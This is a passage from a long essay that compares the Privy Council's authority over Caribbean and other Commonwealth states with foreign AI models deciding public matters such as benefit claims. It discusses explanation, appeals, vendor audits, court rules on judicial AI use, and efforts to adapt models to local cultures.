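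Oddly, Jamaica could therefore end appeals to the Privy Council with a simple majority if it joined no other court, but it needed two-thirds of each house to join the regional one. The prime minister picks 13 of Jamaica's 21 senators, one short of two-thirds, and the opposition leader picks the other eight. In 2015 Mark Golding, then justice minister, reintroduced the three bills and argued that a referendum would be "a huge mistake". His party lost power the next year, and the plan lapsed.

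The constitutions of Grenada and of Antigua and Barbuda are even stricter. They require two-thirds of the votes in a referendum, so either country would have to keep the Privy Council even if 60% voted to leave.

Awkwardly, the judges in London were ruling on their own replacement. Morris thinks the decision held back the growth of constitutional authority within Jamaica. Yet the judges were applying a constitution that Jamaica had kept since independence, and Jamaicans had brought the case. Entrenchment also has a good purpose, since it stops a government with a narrow majority from weakening the courts that hold it to account. But in 2005 it made it harder for Jamaicans to replace a court that did not answer to them.

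### What the vendor would have to explain

The grandmother's refusal letter might say only that her pension is above the limit for one person. That would be accurate but of little use, because it leaves out the step she would dispute. A better letter would say that the office counted her grandson in his mother's household, and that she can challenge this by showing he lives with her.

Abiri distinguishes two obstacles to such explanations. A model's calculations may be too complex for anyone to follow, or the company may keep its data and instructions secret. Contracts and laws can deal with secrecy but not complexity. Where nobody can explain an individual result, he would accept a published account of what the system is meant to do, a short letter in plain language about any serious decision, and a reliable way to have it reconsidered.

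A model can write the letter itself, but its explanation may not describe what produced the refusal. Dame Victoria Sharp gave this warning in a 2026 lecture, which Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence*. The office could check the explanation by rerunning the claim with the boy counted in his grandmother's household. If the refusal becomes an approval, the refusal depended on where he was counted, whatever the model wrote.

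She also needs someone on the island who has time to hear her appeal, did not approve the original refusal and has the power to overturn it. The official who reviews the model's decisions is a poor candidate, because if he checks 400 in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each. Abiri would also set short, published deadlines, and would not let an agency's silence count as a refusal.

Individual appeals can still leave most mistakes in place. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 families with informal foster children, and ten of them appeal and win. The other 90 get nothing unless the office looks for similar cases and rewrites the model's instructions. Privy Council rulings bind the courts below, so one litigant's appeal can change the law for people who could not afford to appeal. An AI system has no rule of precedent unless the office creates one.

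### Changes, audits and the cost of leaving

A vendor can change its model after the island has tested and approved it. Curl and colleagues contrast such a model with a judge's clerks, whom the judge vets and employs. A commercial model remains under its developer's control, and a customer can't easily verify what the developer says about the model's values.

The office could protect itself by keeping a set of, say, 200 old claims with agreed answers, including many from unusual families. The contract would require the vendor to give notice of a new version and keep the old one running for some months. If the new version decided nine of the 200 claims differently, staff could read those nine before the new version decided any real claims. A model that the office downloads and runs itself will not change without the office's knowledge, but the office has to find and fix faults without the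 vendor.

Outsiders need access too, since the office may not want to find its own mistakes. Colombia's Constitutional Court has held that officials violated the right to public information by refusing to disclose the source code of a public health app, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Source code reveals less about a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. An auditor of the benefits office would learn more if allowed to read the office's instructions to the model and the record of decisions, and to submit thousands of test claims.

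If the model harms the grandmother, she needs someone she can sue locally. A judgment against a company with no office or property on the island might bring her nothing. The simplest solution is to make the benefits office liable to her and let it recover the money from the vendor under their contract. The office would then have a reason to negotiate good terms, which a claimant cannot do.

The office's threat to change supplier is only as strong as its ability to carry it out. Suppose moving to a rival would cost $150,000 in new software, testing and staff training, and the rival's better service would be worth $30,000 a year to the office. The move would take five years to pay for itself. A vendor that knows this can ignore quite serious complaints. The office can lower the cost of moving by owning its records, instructions and test claims, and by having some officials keep deciding claims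 without the model. These measures cost money every year, and a finance minister may see them as waste until the office needs them.

### What courts now require

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case that Juan Manuel Padilla had decided with help from ChatGPT. The judges wanted to know whether a judge or a machine had decided it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System* (Herrera, 2024) connects this question to the principle of the "natural judge", which gives people the right to have their case decided by the judge the law has assigned to them.

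The court found no breach of due process. Padilla's written ruling identified the relevant law and an earlier similar case, concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care, and then turned to ChatGPT. From this order, the judges inferred that he had made up his mind before consulting it. The order is fairly weak evidence, because a judge could ask a model first and still mention it last in the ruling. The court did find that he had fallen short on transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the family's privacy by keeping their details out of his questions.

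The court listed 12 principles for judges who use AI, including human control, verification and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also gave the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, four months to publish guidance. The council has since done so. In a survey it cited, about 92% of respondents had wanted such rules.

The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, took a stricter line in July 2025. Its policy, described in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, bars district judges and their staff from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They must also avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless a higher court has approved them. Courts must record every use of AI and how a person checked the result. The High Court was worried about privacy and about losing public trust in judicial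 decisions, according to *'AI Tools Not Be Used To Arrive At Judgments'* (Jennath, 2025).

India may soon have national rules on the use of AI in courts. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment in June, would hold the officer who uses an AI system solely accountable for the decision. He could not excuse a bad decision by saying that the system was opaque or had invented something. He would have to take reasonable care to check its output, but he could skip the check if he wrote down his reasons, which could become a large loophole. The draft would also prohibit using AI to sentence offenders or judge witnesses' credibility, as The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports. The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran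 (2026).

The Indian draft covers vendors, including foreign companies, in unusual detail. A vendor would remain accountable for its system's accuracy and fairness for as long as it is in use. According to LawStreet, contracts would have to specify who owns the data, protect courts from liability for defects in the vendor's system, and bar the vendor from retraining models on court data without written approval. Such terms would help with liability and the cost of switching vendors.

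The draft's audit rules are weaker. Courts would have to inspect their AI systems at least once a year, but Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that they could not share source code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* objects that public trust requires independent review, which auditors could carry out under a duty of confidentiality. It also notes that the draft sets no deadlines or compensation for people harmed by misuse of AI.

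Trinidad and Tobago, which still sends appeals to London, adopted rules in July 2026 that let judges and lawyers use AI for limited research and drafting but not to replace their own judgement. People who file documents must disclose any use of AI (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary* (2026)). In October the judiciary of England and Wales also announced that AI could support judges' decisions but not replace them (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*).

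The US federal courts told judges in July 2025 not to delegate core judicial functions to AI. They did not publish this guidance, so a litigant could not have read it to check whether a judge had followed it. The guidance's contents emerged in a letter to a senator after two judges admitted that AI had contributed to errors in court documents, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters.

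All these measures keep a human responsible for the decision, so no one has to work out how to question or remove a model. But a responsible judge can still absorb a model's assumptions. Sharp fears that a system will offer "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". The rules are also written for courts. India's would cover a tribunal that hears benefit appeals, but probably not the office that refused the claim, where most claimants' cases end.

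European data-protection law goes further in regulating public offices. It generally prohibits software from making decisions with legal effects on its own, unless an exception applies, such as a law that allows these decisions and provides safeguards. An island government outside Europe would have to pass its own law to impose the same restriction.

### Abiri's principles and Lazar's duty

Abiri argues that better performance will not bring about acceptance, which he calls recognition, but that law can create conditions in which acceptance may develop. He proposes three principles.

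Integration means that the rules come from a source the community already expects to make them. On the island, parliament or a minister with the legal power would adopt the model's instructions about households after public consultation. For a model used in many countries, Abiri suggests a common set of rules to which each country adds its own. He calls one version of this idea "public constitutional AI", because a public body would write the kind of constitution that AI companies now write for themselves.

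Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people already know how to use. The office might publish a short guide that uses the same terms as its refusal letters, announce changes in advance and keep a log of them. Putting thousands of pages of technical documents online would count as transparency, but few claimants could use them.

Contestation means a second review by an impartial person who can see the record, reverse the decision and put right the harm. If many appeals succeed for the same reason, the office should change the rule.

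The principles are sensible, but they mainly concern acceptance, and a government could use them to win more acceptance than it deserves. Abiri cites research in China which found that people saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had an orderly legal form. He warns that an office can set up consultations and appeals that never change anything. People may eventually notice, but a policy can hurt many of them before then. A small country may also have too little bargaining power to make a foreign company follow publicly written rules, although it can still write its own instructions and refuse to buy from a vendor whose model doesn't follow them.

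The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a moral argument for explanation. Companies and governments exercise power through software, he argues, because it affects what people know, what they can have and what options they get. They must have proper authority to use that power and must follow fair procedures. Members of the community can check whether they do only if they explain how they use it. In Abiri's summary, they owe the public reasons "sufficient for a reasonable person to determine" whether the system governs legitimately.

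Lazar thinks this duty is owed to the community as a whole. The grandmother's neighbours, who may never claim a grant, could therefore also ask who wrote the instructions, why the ministry chose this vendor and how often the model refuses families like hers. Even a good letter explaining her decision could not answer those questions. But explanation alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule, since a minister could explain clearly that he had no legal power to install the model.

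### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is something like a final court for speech on Facebook and Instagram. It reviews the company's decisions about posts from almost anywhere in the world. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from many countries, choose a small number of appeals and publish the reasons for their decisions. Meta must follow a decision about a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's advice about its rules.

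The Board has corrected Meta on important matters. In 2021 it agreed that Meta was right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that Meta's rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. Meta replaced it with a two-year suspension. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", to describe people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word has several meanings, and the rule had led to the removal of news reports and neutral discussion. Meta agreed to change it.

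People affected by a foreign AI model might want these kinds of correction, including one about the meaning of a word. But the Board depends on Meta, the company it judges. Meta wrote the Board's charter, chose its first leaders and funds it through a trust. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the Board, which later criticised how hastily Meta had acted. The Privy Council, by contrast, could strike down laws that Jamaica's parliament had passed to replace it.

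Abiri accepts that such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary and can justify how it moderates speech, but he argues that they cannot justify the company having so much power over speech. Even if the Board decided every appeal perfectly, a Jamaican could still ask who had authorised a Californian company to set the limits of political argument in Jamaica.

Britain did not ask Jamaicans for permission to set up the Privy Council either. But Jamaica's constitution later gave the court its place in the country's law, and Jamaicans' representatives can remove it. No parliament has given the Oversight Board a similar place. A parliament could pass a law recognising, under certain conditions, the decisions of the Board or of an appeals body run by an AI vendor. That body would then have a stronger claim to authority, provided the country could later withdraw its recognition.

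### Judges are supposed to be hard to remove

Defenders of the Privy Council can reply that judges should not fear the people they judge. Courts that anyone can easily remove cannot protect unpopular people. Singapore's ministers would have liked to remove the judges who cleared J. B. Jeyaretnam, and he was lucky that they couldn't. Sharp observed that in other countries the capture of the courts began with changes to how judges are appointed, promoted, disciplined or replaced.

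Judicial independence is a good reason to limit the removal of judges, but not to limit other forms of accountability. A judge with a secure job can still publish reasons, and another court can still overturn her ruling. Judicial independence also doesn't explain why Britain alone should control appointments, since an independent commission can protect judges from ministers, as it does at the Caribbean Court of Justice. When a country leaves the Privy Council, no judge loses a job for deciding a case honestly, although a government can end appeals partly to punish a court, as Singapore's did.

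The reply also shows a danger in making AI vendors too easy to replace. Suppose the ministry tests three models on the same 1,000 claims. They approve 610, 540 and 480, and the minister picks the third to save money. If its vendor later makes it approve more claims, he can switch to another. Vendors would soon learn that the ministry wanted models that approve fewer claims. They would be answering to the government that pays them, and the grandmother would be worse off than with a vendor the minister could not easily replace.

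Claimants would be safer if the ministry's power to drop a vendor came with conditions. Parliament could require the ministry to publish its reasons and test results, and an independent body could check that the replacement model met the legal standard before it decided any claims. Claimants should also be able to trigger a review, since they are the ones who notice bad refusals.

### A lower standard for global institutions

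Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that critics often ask too much of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Nobody elects these bodies directly, and no world democracy exists to control them. Rejecting them all for that reason would mean losing benefits that states cannot easily get alone.

Buchanan and Keohane therefore propose a lower standard, which an institution can meet without being fully just or democratic. Democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in serious violations of basic human rights, it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should not grossly contradict its stated aims and procedures. It must also release enough information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge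 the terms on which it is accountable.

The Privy Council does fairly well by this standard. It publishes its reasons, and several democracies continue to use it. It does less well when compared with the alternatives, because Jamaica could have a Caribbean or Jamaican final court instead. But Buchanan and Keohane also consider how hard it is to move to a better institution, and the two-thirds majority requirement has made that hard for Jamaica.

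Their standard was designed for institutions that states create together, so it fits a private vendor imperfectly. An elected government's contract might supply some consent, and faster grants would be a benefit. But a vendor that keeps its instructions secret, changes its model without notice and allows no outside testing would fail even this modest standard, because the islanders could not find out whether it met the other conditions.

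## Whether making the decision-maker more local wins acceptance

The two versions of the membership claim differ on whether learning local ways makes an outsider more acceptable. If people object to a foreign decision-maker because it applies foreign norms, they should object less as it learns theirs. But if they object because it has no standing to decide for them, they may welcome its better decisions and still want it gone.

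British governments and judges tried for well over a century to make the Privy Council less foreign to the places it served. They put colonial judges on the bench, deferred to local custom, held hearings abroad and eventually helped litigants with their visas. AI developers have started to adapt their models in comparable ways.

### Judges from the places concerned

India had the most local expertise on the bench. An 1871 act let the Crown include chief justices from Bengal, Madras and Bombay among the court's four paid members. Richardson (2012) found in *The Privy Council as the Final Court for the British Empire* that judges with long Indian experience regularly sat on Indian cases, which made up 659 of the 952 appeals decided between 1925 and 1931.

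Most of the early experts were British officials and judges who had worked in India. Ibhawoh writes that the first South Asian judge, Syed Ameer Ali, joined in 1909. Dinshaw Mulla, who wrote leading textbooks on Hindu and Islamic law, followed in 1930. India still ended appeals in 1949, and even admirers of the court's work on Hindu law supported the bill.

Africa had far less representation on the Privy Council. Apart from South Africans, no African judge joined until the Nigerian Adetokunbo Ademola in 1962. Nigeria ended its appeals to the Council the next year.

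Canada is a closer test, because Britain offered it a seat on the court to keep it from ending appeals. Lord Jowitt, who ruled in 1947 that Canada could end them, privately hoped that it wouldn't. Stevens, in *Vignettes from the End of Empire*, describes how Jowitt persuaded Britain's prime minister to put Canada's chief justice, Thibaudeau Rinfret, on the court. Jowitt later admitted that he had hoped, "rather against hope", that this would change minds in Ottawa. Canada ended appeals in 1949. At a dinner the following year to celebrate the Canadian Supreme Court's new status, every speaker praised the Privy Council. The British High Commissioner reported that Canadians saw the change as a natural step in their country's growth.

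The seat was a poor test in one respect, because Canadians hadn't picked the judge who filled it and might have valued one they had chosen themselves. Rinfret kept asking to sit in London after Canada had ended appeals, and in 1955 a British official wrote that the senior judges in London and Canadian lawyers thought he wasn't good enough.

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, did suggest its own judge. It sent more appeals than any other country in the early 1950s, and its government offered to pay half of a £4,000 salary, but the British Treasury would not pay the other half. L. M. D. De Silva arrived in London in January 1953 and at first heard only Ceylonese cases, because the tax authorities threatened to tax his income if he heard others. He became vital to the court's work and eventually received £5 a day in expenses. Ceylon kept its appeals for almost two more decades, until it became a republic.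 This was the best result of any of these appointments, though Ceylon was already a loyal user of the court before De Silva came.

Ghana's attorney general asked for two seats on the court in 1957, and London agreed to one. Lord Home, the minister responsible for Commonwealth relations, suggested telling Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, that the other countries using the court objected to having their appeals heard by judges who came from neither their own country nor Britain. Home wanted to avoid a charge of racial discrimination, so he had a motive to exaggerate. But the difficulty was real, because a Ghanaian judge would make the court less British without making it more local for Canada or Ceylon. Nkrumah withdrew his candidate, and Ghana stopped using the court in 1960.

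The court has recently revived the practice of seating overseas judges. When Sir Anthony Smellie came from the Cayman Islands to sit in January 2026, he credited the change to Lord Reed, the court's chairman, and named three earlier Caribbean members (JCPC (2026)). One of them, Telford Georges, called keeping the court a compromise of sovereignty, so a seat on the bench evidently did not answer that objection for every judge who held one.

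### A court that travels

British officials also considered having the whole court travel to the places it served. In early 1943 the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, wrote a secret memorandum proposing a "peripatetic court" that would tour the Empire (De, 2014, *A Peripatetic World Court*). Lord Maugham had already recommended the idea to Canadian lawyers in 1935, arguing that air travel had removed many of the practical difficulties. Kenya's attorney general later suggested adding Lagos, Nairobi and Salisbury to the circuit.

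By the late 1950s the plan had grown into a proposal for a Commonwealth Court of Appeal, with judges from many member states. It would also have heard British appeals, answering the complaint that Britain kept a second-class court for its colonies. Ibhawoh records that even supporters feared that giving seats to particular countries would lower standards, and that new states might demand influence over which judges came. Those states would have been asking for control over who judged them, which they were owed under the standing version of the membership claim. African nationalists mostly saw the scheme as the old court under a new name, and the new court was never created.

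The Privy Council first sat outside London in December 2006, when five judges spent five days in the Bahamas. It had turned down earlier invitations, including one from Hong Kong. *Never before in the history of England* (Bishop, 2007) reports a warm welcome. The president of the local bar association said the visit would make a distant body seem human, and that it was important "for the persons who govern to see those who they are governing". He meant this as a compliment, but a critic of the court could also have described the judges as governing the Bahamas. Lord Bingham, who led the visit, said that nobody would try to stop the Bahamas from leaving the court's jurisdiction.

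The judges returned to The Bahamas a year later (BFSB's *Privy Council Meets in The Bahamas for Second Consecutive Year* (2008)), and the court sat in Mauritius in 2010. In 2022 it announced its first sitting in a British overseas territory, the Cayman Islands (JCPC (2022)). It will sit in Bermuda in April 2027. Bermuda's attorney general said the visit "brings justice closer to the people it serves", while the premier stressed the court's value to an international financial centre (JCPC's *Judicial Committee of the Privy Council to sit in Bermuda*).

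Jamaica could also have had a visit. Jamaica Observer's *Privy Council shocker!* (2015) reported an April 2010 letter in which the court's registrar wrote that two of its most senior judges would be delighted to receive a formal invitation for 2011. The newspaper could not find out how the government had replied. Five years after the letter, Mark Golding, justice minister in the next government, asked the Senate to replace the court, saying that only condemned prisoners and the very rich reached it and that an appeal cost tens of millions of Jamaican dollars. A week of hearings in Kingston would have spared a few litigants the flight, but it would not have changed who could afford the lawyers.

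Video has improved access more than travel has. The court offers hearings that some people attend by video link, and it adjusts its hours for distant time zones. Smellie and Dame Janice Pereira can sit from the Caribbean (UK Supreme Court, *UKSC and JCPC User Group Meeting*, 2026). At the same meeting, however, a judge said the court would probably consult on raising its fees, which it had not changed since 2013.

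The free visa of September 2026 saves Jamaican parties to an appeal and their lawyers about 31,000 Jamaican dollars each, but it does not cover their wider families. The court's registrar presented it as a response to users' feedback (JCPC's *Gratis visa application process for parties attending the Judicial Committee*). Jamaica's foreign minister welcomed it, though her government had asked Britain to drop the visa requirement altogether. Peter Champagnie, one of the two attorneys who still objected, told the Jamaica Gleaner that the concession made it more urgent for Jamaica to settle on a final court of its own or join the Caribbean one.

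### Deference to local conditions

The judges could also adapt by leaving some questions to local courts. A Bengali case produced one of the clearest statements of this policy. In 1909 a landowner's family believed they had cremated him. Twelve years later a wandering ascetic said that he was the landowner and that holy men had rescued him from the funeral ground during a storm. About 1,500 witnesses testified in a trial that lasted 608 days, and two Indian courts believed him.

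In 1946 the Privy Council refused to reopen the facts of a case. It said it would be especially reluctant to disturb findings that two local courts agreed on when they concerned "manners customs or sentiments peculiar to the country", whose significance the local courts understood best. Richardson notes that lawyers still cite the ruling, usually without mentioning the facts of the case.

The Privy Council later deferred to local courts on the law itself. In 1964 Britain's highest court narrowed the use of exemplary damages, which punish a wrongdoer instead of merely compensating the victim. Australia's High Court declined to follow in a libel case brought by a politician named Uren, and a newspaper company appealed to London. The Privy Council ruled in 1967 that where judges had largely shaped a country's policy, that country's highest court could decide whether to change it (*Australian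 Consolidated Press Limited v Uren*), so English and Australian law could now differ without either being wrong. A later study of the litigation, *Uren v John Fairfax & Sons Pty Ltd (1966)*, credits the ruling with a new framework for applying the common law outside England.

In *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin*, the 1996 New Zealand case about negligent building inspections, the judges went further and praised such differences. Rose quotes Lord Lloyd, who wrote that the common law's ability to adapt to different countries was "not a weakness, but one of its great strengths".

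The judges in London still chose whether to defer. They decided when local conditions mattered and, in the Cook Islands tuna case of 2022, what the chiefs' evidence of custom established. They also had to decide who spoke for a country. Lord Haldane said in the 1920s that the court admitted Indian appeals more freely than South African ones because it followed each country's wishes. Another judge, Rankin, remarked that litigants, lawyers, governments and the public might all want different things.

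### What followed the reforms

| Place | Step towards it | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| India | Judges with Indian experience from 1871; deference on custom, 1946 | Left in 1949 |
| Canada | Seat for its chief justice, late 1940s | Left in 1949 |
| Ceylon | Seat for De Silva, 1953 | Left in 1971 or 1972 |
| Nigeria | Seat for Ademola, 1962 | Left in 1963 |
| Australia | *Uren*, 1967 | Began leaving in 1968, finished in 1986 |
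| New Zealand | *Hamlin*, 1996 | Left in 2003 |
| Bahamas | Sittings in 2006 and 2007 | Still uses the court |
| Cayman Islands | Sitting in 2022; Smellie on the bench, 2026 | Still uses the court |

London often adapted because a country was already likely to leave, so the first six rows may make adaptation look less effective than it was. Sittings have the opposite bias, because the court visits places whose governments invite it, and a government planning to leave has little reason to do so.

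The reasons people gave for leaving are more informative than the dates. By 1996 New Zealand's judges were free to apply their own view of what a home is worth, but its parliament still ended appeals to the Privy Council, citing national identity as well as local conditions. In Canada, India and New Zealand, greater respect for local knowledge resolved one complaint but not the complaint about status. None of these countries gained control over appointments, so we cannot tell from their history whether they would have stayed if they had jointly run the Privy Council.

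### Telling a model where it is

The easiest way to adapt an AI model to a country is to name the country in its instructions. In the 2024 version of their study, Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer survey questions as an average person born and living in a given country. With the three newest models they tested, this brought the answers closer to local opinion in 71% to 81% of 107 countries and territories. In the other 20 to 30 or so, depending on the model, the instruction made no difference or moved the answers further from local opinion.

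Those models are now old. Newer ones can place countries quite accurately on the map of values and could presumably describe most countries' customs if asked. Using that knowledge in a particular case is harder. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the fictional users named their countries, but the advice to Nigerians was still far more individualist than Nigerian opinion. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country moved a model's answers towards the views of people there but sometimes produced a stereotype of them.

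Telling a model to imitate the average person also hides disagreement. Suppose 70% of islanders would count an informally fostered child as part of the household and 30% would not. A model that imitates the typical islander will count the child every time, which suits the grandmother. But if a religious minority has a family custom that most islanders reject, the model will also reject claims based on that custom every time.

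It would be safer for the benefits office to give the AI a written rule about foster children than to give it the island's name. Someone on the island would have to write the rule, and so make the value judgement.

### Training on local text

Developers can also change the model itself, by training it further on local text or examples of local judgements. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), had models play Egyptian and American survey respondents. The models matched a country's answers better when their training had included more text in that country's main language and when the questions were in that language. They did worst on sensitive social topics and when playing people from underrepresented groups.

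*CultureLLM*, a 2024 study by Cheng Li and colleagues, used very little local material to train versions of a model for nine cultures. The researchers took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, generated many rewordings, and paired them with each culture's average answers. On 60 sets of test questions, many about whether a remark was offensive, these versions beat GPT-3.5 by about 8% on average. The result suggests that a small country could afford this kind of training, though each version learned its culture from average answers to 50 survey questions.

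Much of the money for local training goes into simply getting a model to understand what people say. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight working systems in seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia, in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. The makers of a reading test for Indian schools recorded about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children because existing software could not understand children's speech. A service for livestock farmers in Tamil Nadu did not have the budget for this. Its developers first added dialect words for terms such as "fever" to the model's instructions, and when the list grew too long, they asked the farmers to use standard Tamil.

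The eight teams worked hard on accuracy and on blocking dangerous answers, but biases of culture, caste and identity "received no attention due to limited time and resources". So a system can answer in a farmer's language and cover his crops, yet still reflect the same assumptions about families as before. A buyer can't tell from the label "locally adapted" whether anyone checked for these biases.

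### Principles from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a model's principles. Participants in this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the rules with broad support across two groups of voters with different opinions, then trained a model on them. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written. The new model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

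Looking for agreement left the model without a principle on whether the individual or the group comes first. One proposal put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so neither was adopted. A model with no principle on such a question falls back on its earlier training, which is probably the source of its lean towards self-expression. A vote like this might therefore leave the foreign default in place on the islanders' question about households.

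Later consultations reached beyond the United States. Also in 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, and a later forum included people in India, Nigeria and Turkey. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge answers to disputed questions, compared their views with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules.

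These exercises give a developer better information about what people want, but the developer still chooses whom to ask, which proposals to adopt and how long to keep them. Canada's chief justice sat on the Privy Council in London on similar terms. If a parliament wrote the principles itself, as Abiri proposes, that would change who decides as well as what information goes into the model.

### Local documents and local experts

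Many developers leave the model unchanged and give it local documents to work from. In this method, called retrieval, software searches a library of approved texts for those relevant to a question and passes them to the model with an instruction to base its answer on them.

FarmerChat advises about 15,000 farmers in India and Africa. The government of Andhra Pradesh wants natural farming without chemicals, so for farmers there the system searches only the state's documents, not FarmerChat's general library. A farmer across the state border may get different advice from the same model. Whether to use pesticides is partly a question of value, and here an elected government has answered it, so a farmer who disagrees with the answer is disagreeing with his own state.

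Retrieval works only if someone has written the right document and added it to the library. When health workers in Rajasthan asked another system, ASHABot, about a new payment for families with baby girls, it could not answer because the policy was missing. Local experts noticed the failures in the daily logs and added it. Rajasthan's government had announced that policy, but no one announces a custom like the islanders', in which grandmothers raise children, so it could stay out of the library for years.

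Several of the projects also have local experts check answers before they go out. Doctors approve every message that CataractBot sends to eye patients in India, and the approved answers carry a badge. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, lets its model answer ordinary questions but sends medical ones to human staff. The model's Swahili answers go out directly, but staff at first reviewed those in Hausa, which the model handled less well. An Indian system for translating court judgments goes furthest, since a judge must approve each translation and the published text states that it has no legal force.

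Such review puts a member of the community between the model and the person it affects. It works when the expert has enough time and can recognise a wrong answer. The doctor checking advice about eye drops meets both conditions, but the official with 72 seconds for each hardship claim does not.

### National models on foreign foundations

A national or regional model seems more likely to win acceptance because local institutions own it. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Chile's national AI centre led the work on Latam-GPT, launched in early 2026 with partners across Latin America. Both teams want to build models with better knowledge of their regions than American models have.

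Both projects have built on foreign models. AI Singapore trained its first small models from scratch, but later versions were models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba that it trained further. Latam-GPT started from Meta's Llama. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than most countries can spend, and a modified foreign model usually performs better than a small local one.

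Foreign norms can enter at other stages too. AceGPT, the model adapted for Arabic speakers, began as Meta's Llama 2. Its makers trained it further on Arabic text, then taught it to follow instructions partly with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and finally rewarded answers that suited local values. The PROMPTS team gave its own model extra training in African languages, and for safety it used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests and responses that Peking University researchers assembled. In Shiksha Copilot, which plans lessons for Indian teachers, GPT-4 writes each plan in English and an Indian model translates it into Kannada, because the Indian model writes better Kannada but weaker lessons.

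It is uncertain how much of a foreign model's original outlook survives further training, but the available comparisons suggest that much of it can. In the test by Czolgowski and Iyasele, a Polish model was not the best at answering as Poles do. Chinese companies train their own models from scratch, yet those models answered value questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. A shared base model cannot explain that result, so shared training text or similar post-training methods must carry some of the same norms. A direct test would give the same value questions to a foreign model and to the national model built from it, then compare both with a local survey. If further training had worked, the national model would be closer to local opinion on families and authority as well as on food and holidays.

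A national model can satisfy a demand for standing even if its norms have hardly changed. Islanders who own a model can open it to inspection, change it and dismiss the people who run it. Barbados gained a share of that kind of control over its final court of appeal when it joined the Caribbean Court of Justice.

Regional ownership again raises the question of who counts as a member. A model from Singapore may seem as foreign in Laos as one from California. Two of the systems that Dennison and colleagues studied came from Indian organisations and now also serve people in Colombia and Bangladesh, for whom the AI was trained elsewhere, in India.

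### Closeness and acceptance

Most of the studies of prompting and local training measured how closely a model's answers matched a survey. *CultureLLM* tested its models on questions such as whether a remark was offensive, and Anthropic's experiment with public principles measured bias and ability. None of this work measured whether the people concerned now thought the model was entitled to decide anything, so it cannot show that a closer match wins acceptance.

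Dennison and colleagues come closer to the question, because they asked why people took up some systems and ignored others. Their evidence is indirect, since they interviewed 17 developers and local experts but no farmers, patients or mothers. Two of the researchers had also helped build three of the eight systems, although they were not interviewed themselves. Using a free advice service is also very different from accepting a refusal.

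Still, the interviews suggest that sponsorship mattered at least as much as fit. The researchers wrote that "AI systems could scale only at the speed of institutional trust." PROMPTS signed agreements with county governments before it started and sends its messages under the county's name. Mothers trusted it as a public service, and it reaches about 350,000 women. FarmerChat tailored its advice to each region but advertised on Facebook, where many farmers assumed that anything free must be a fraud. The livestock service relied on volunteers with no official backing and has fewer than 500 users.

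The comparison is rough, because these projects differed in cost, subject and age as well as in sponsorship. It fits the standing version better than the knowledge version, since people responded to whose service it was. But a county's name on a message can win trust whether or not county officials control the model's output. A mother who relies on that name has accepted the county's authority, and she may not know that the reply came from another organisation's model.

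## Who accepts outside decision-makers: votes, surveys and experiments

Politicians made most of the decisions to leave the Privy Council, so those departures are weak evidence of what the public thought of it. Three countries that still use the court have held referendums on replacing it, and voters rejected the change every time.

All three could have joined the Caribbean Court of Justice. When O'Brien wrote *The end of the Caribbean Court of Justice?* (2018), eight independent Caribbean states with just under five million people still sent their appeals to London. Four states with under 1.5 million people used the regional court, and Saint Lucia has since joined them. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago had paid almost 57% of the trust fund that finances the regional court, yet neither used it for appeals. The British territories that keep the Privy Council are less informative, because keeping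 it is part of their wider tie to Britain.

### Three countries vote

St Vincent and the Grenadines voted first, on 25 November 2009. People could only accept or reject, as a whole, a new constitution that would have replaced the Privy Council with the Caribbean court. It would also have replaced the Queen with a president, changed how the country elects its parliament, confirmed that the death penalty was lawful and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman.

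Parliament had started the reform unanimously in 2002, but by the end the governing party was campaigning for Yes and the opposition for No. Many voters told foreign observers that they would vote out of loyalty to the government or frustration with it (Organization of American States, 2010).

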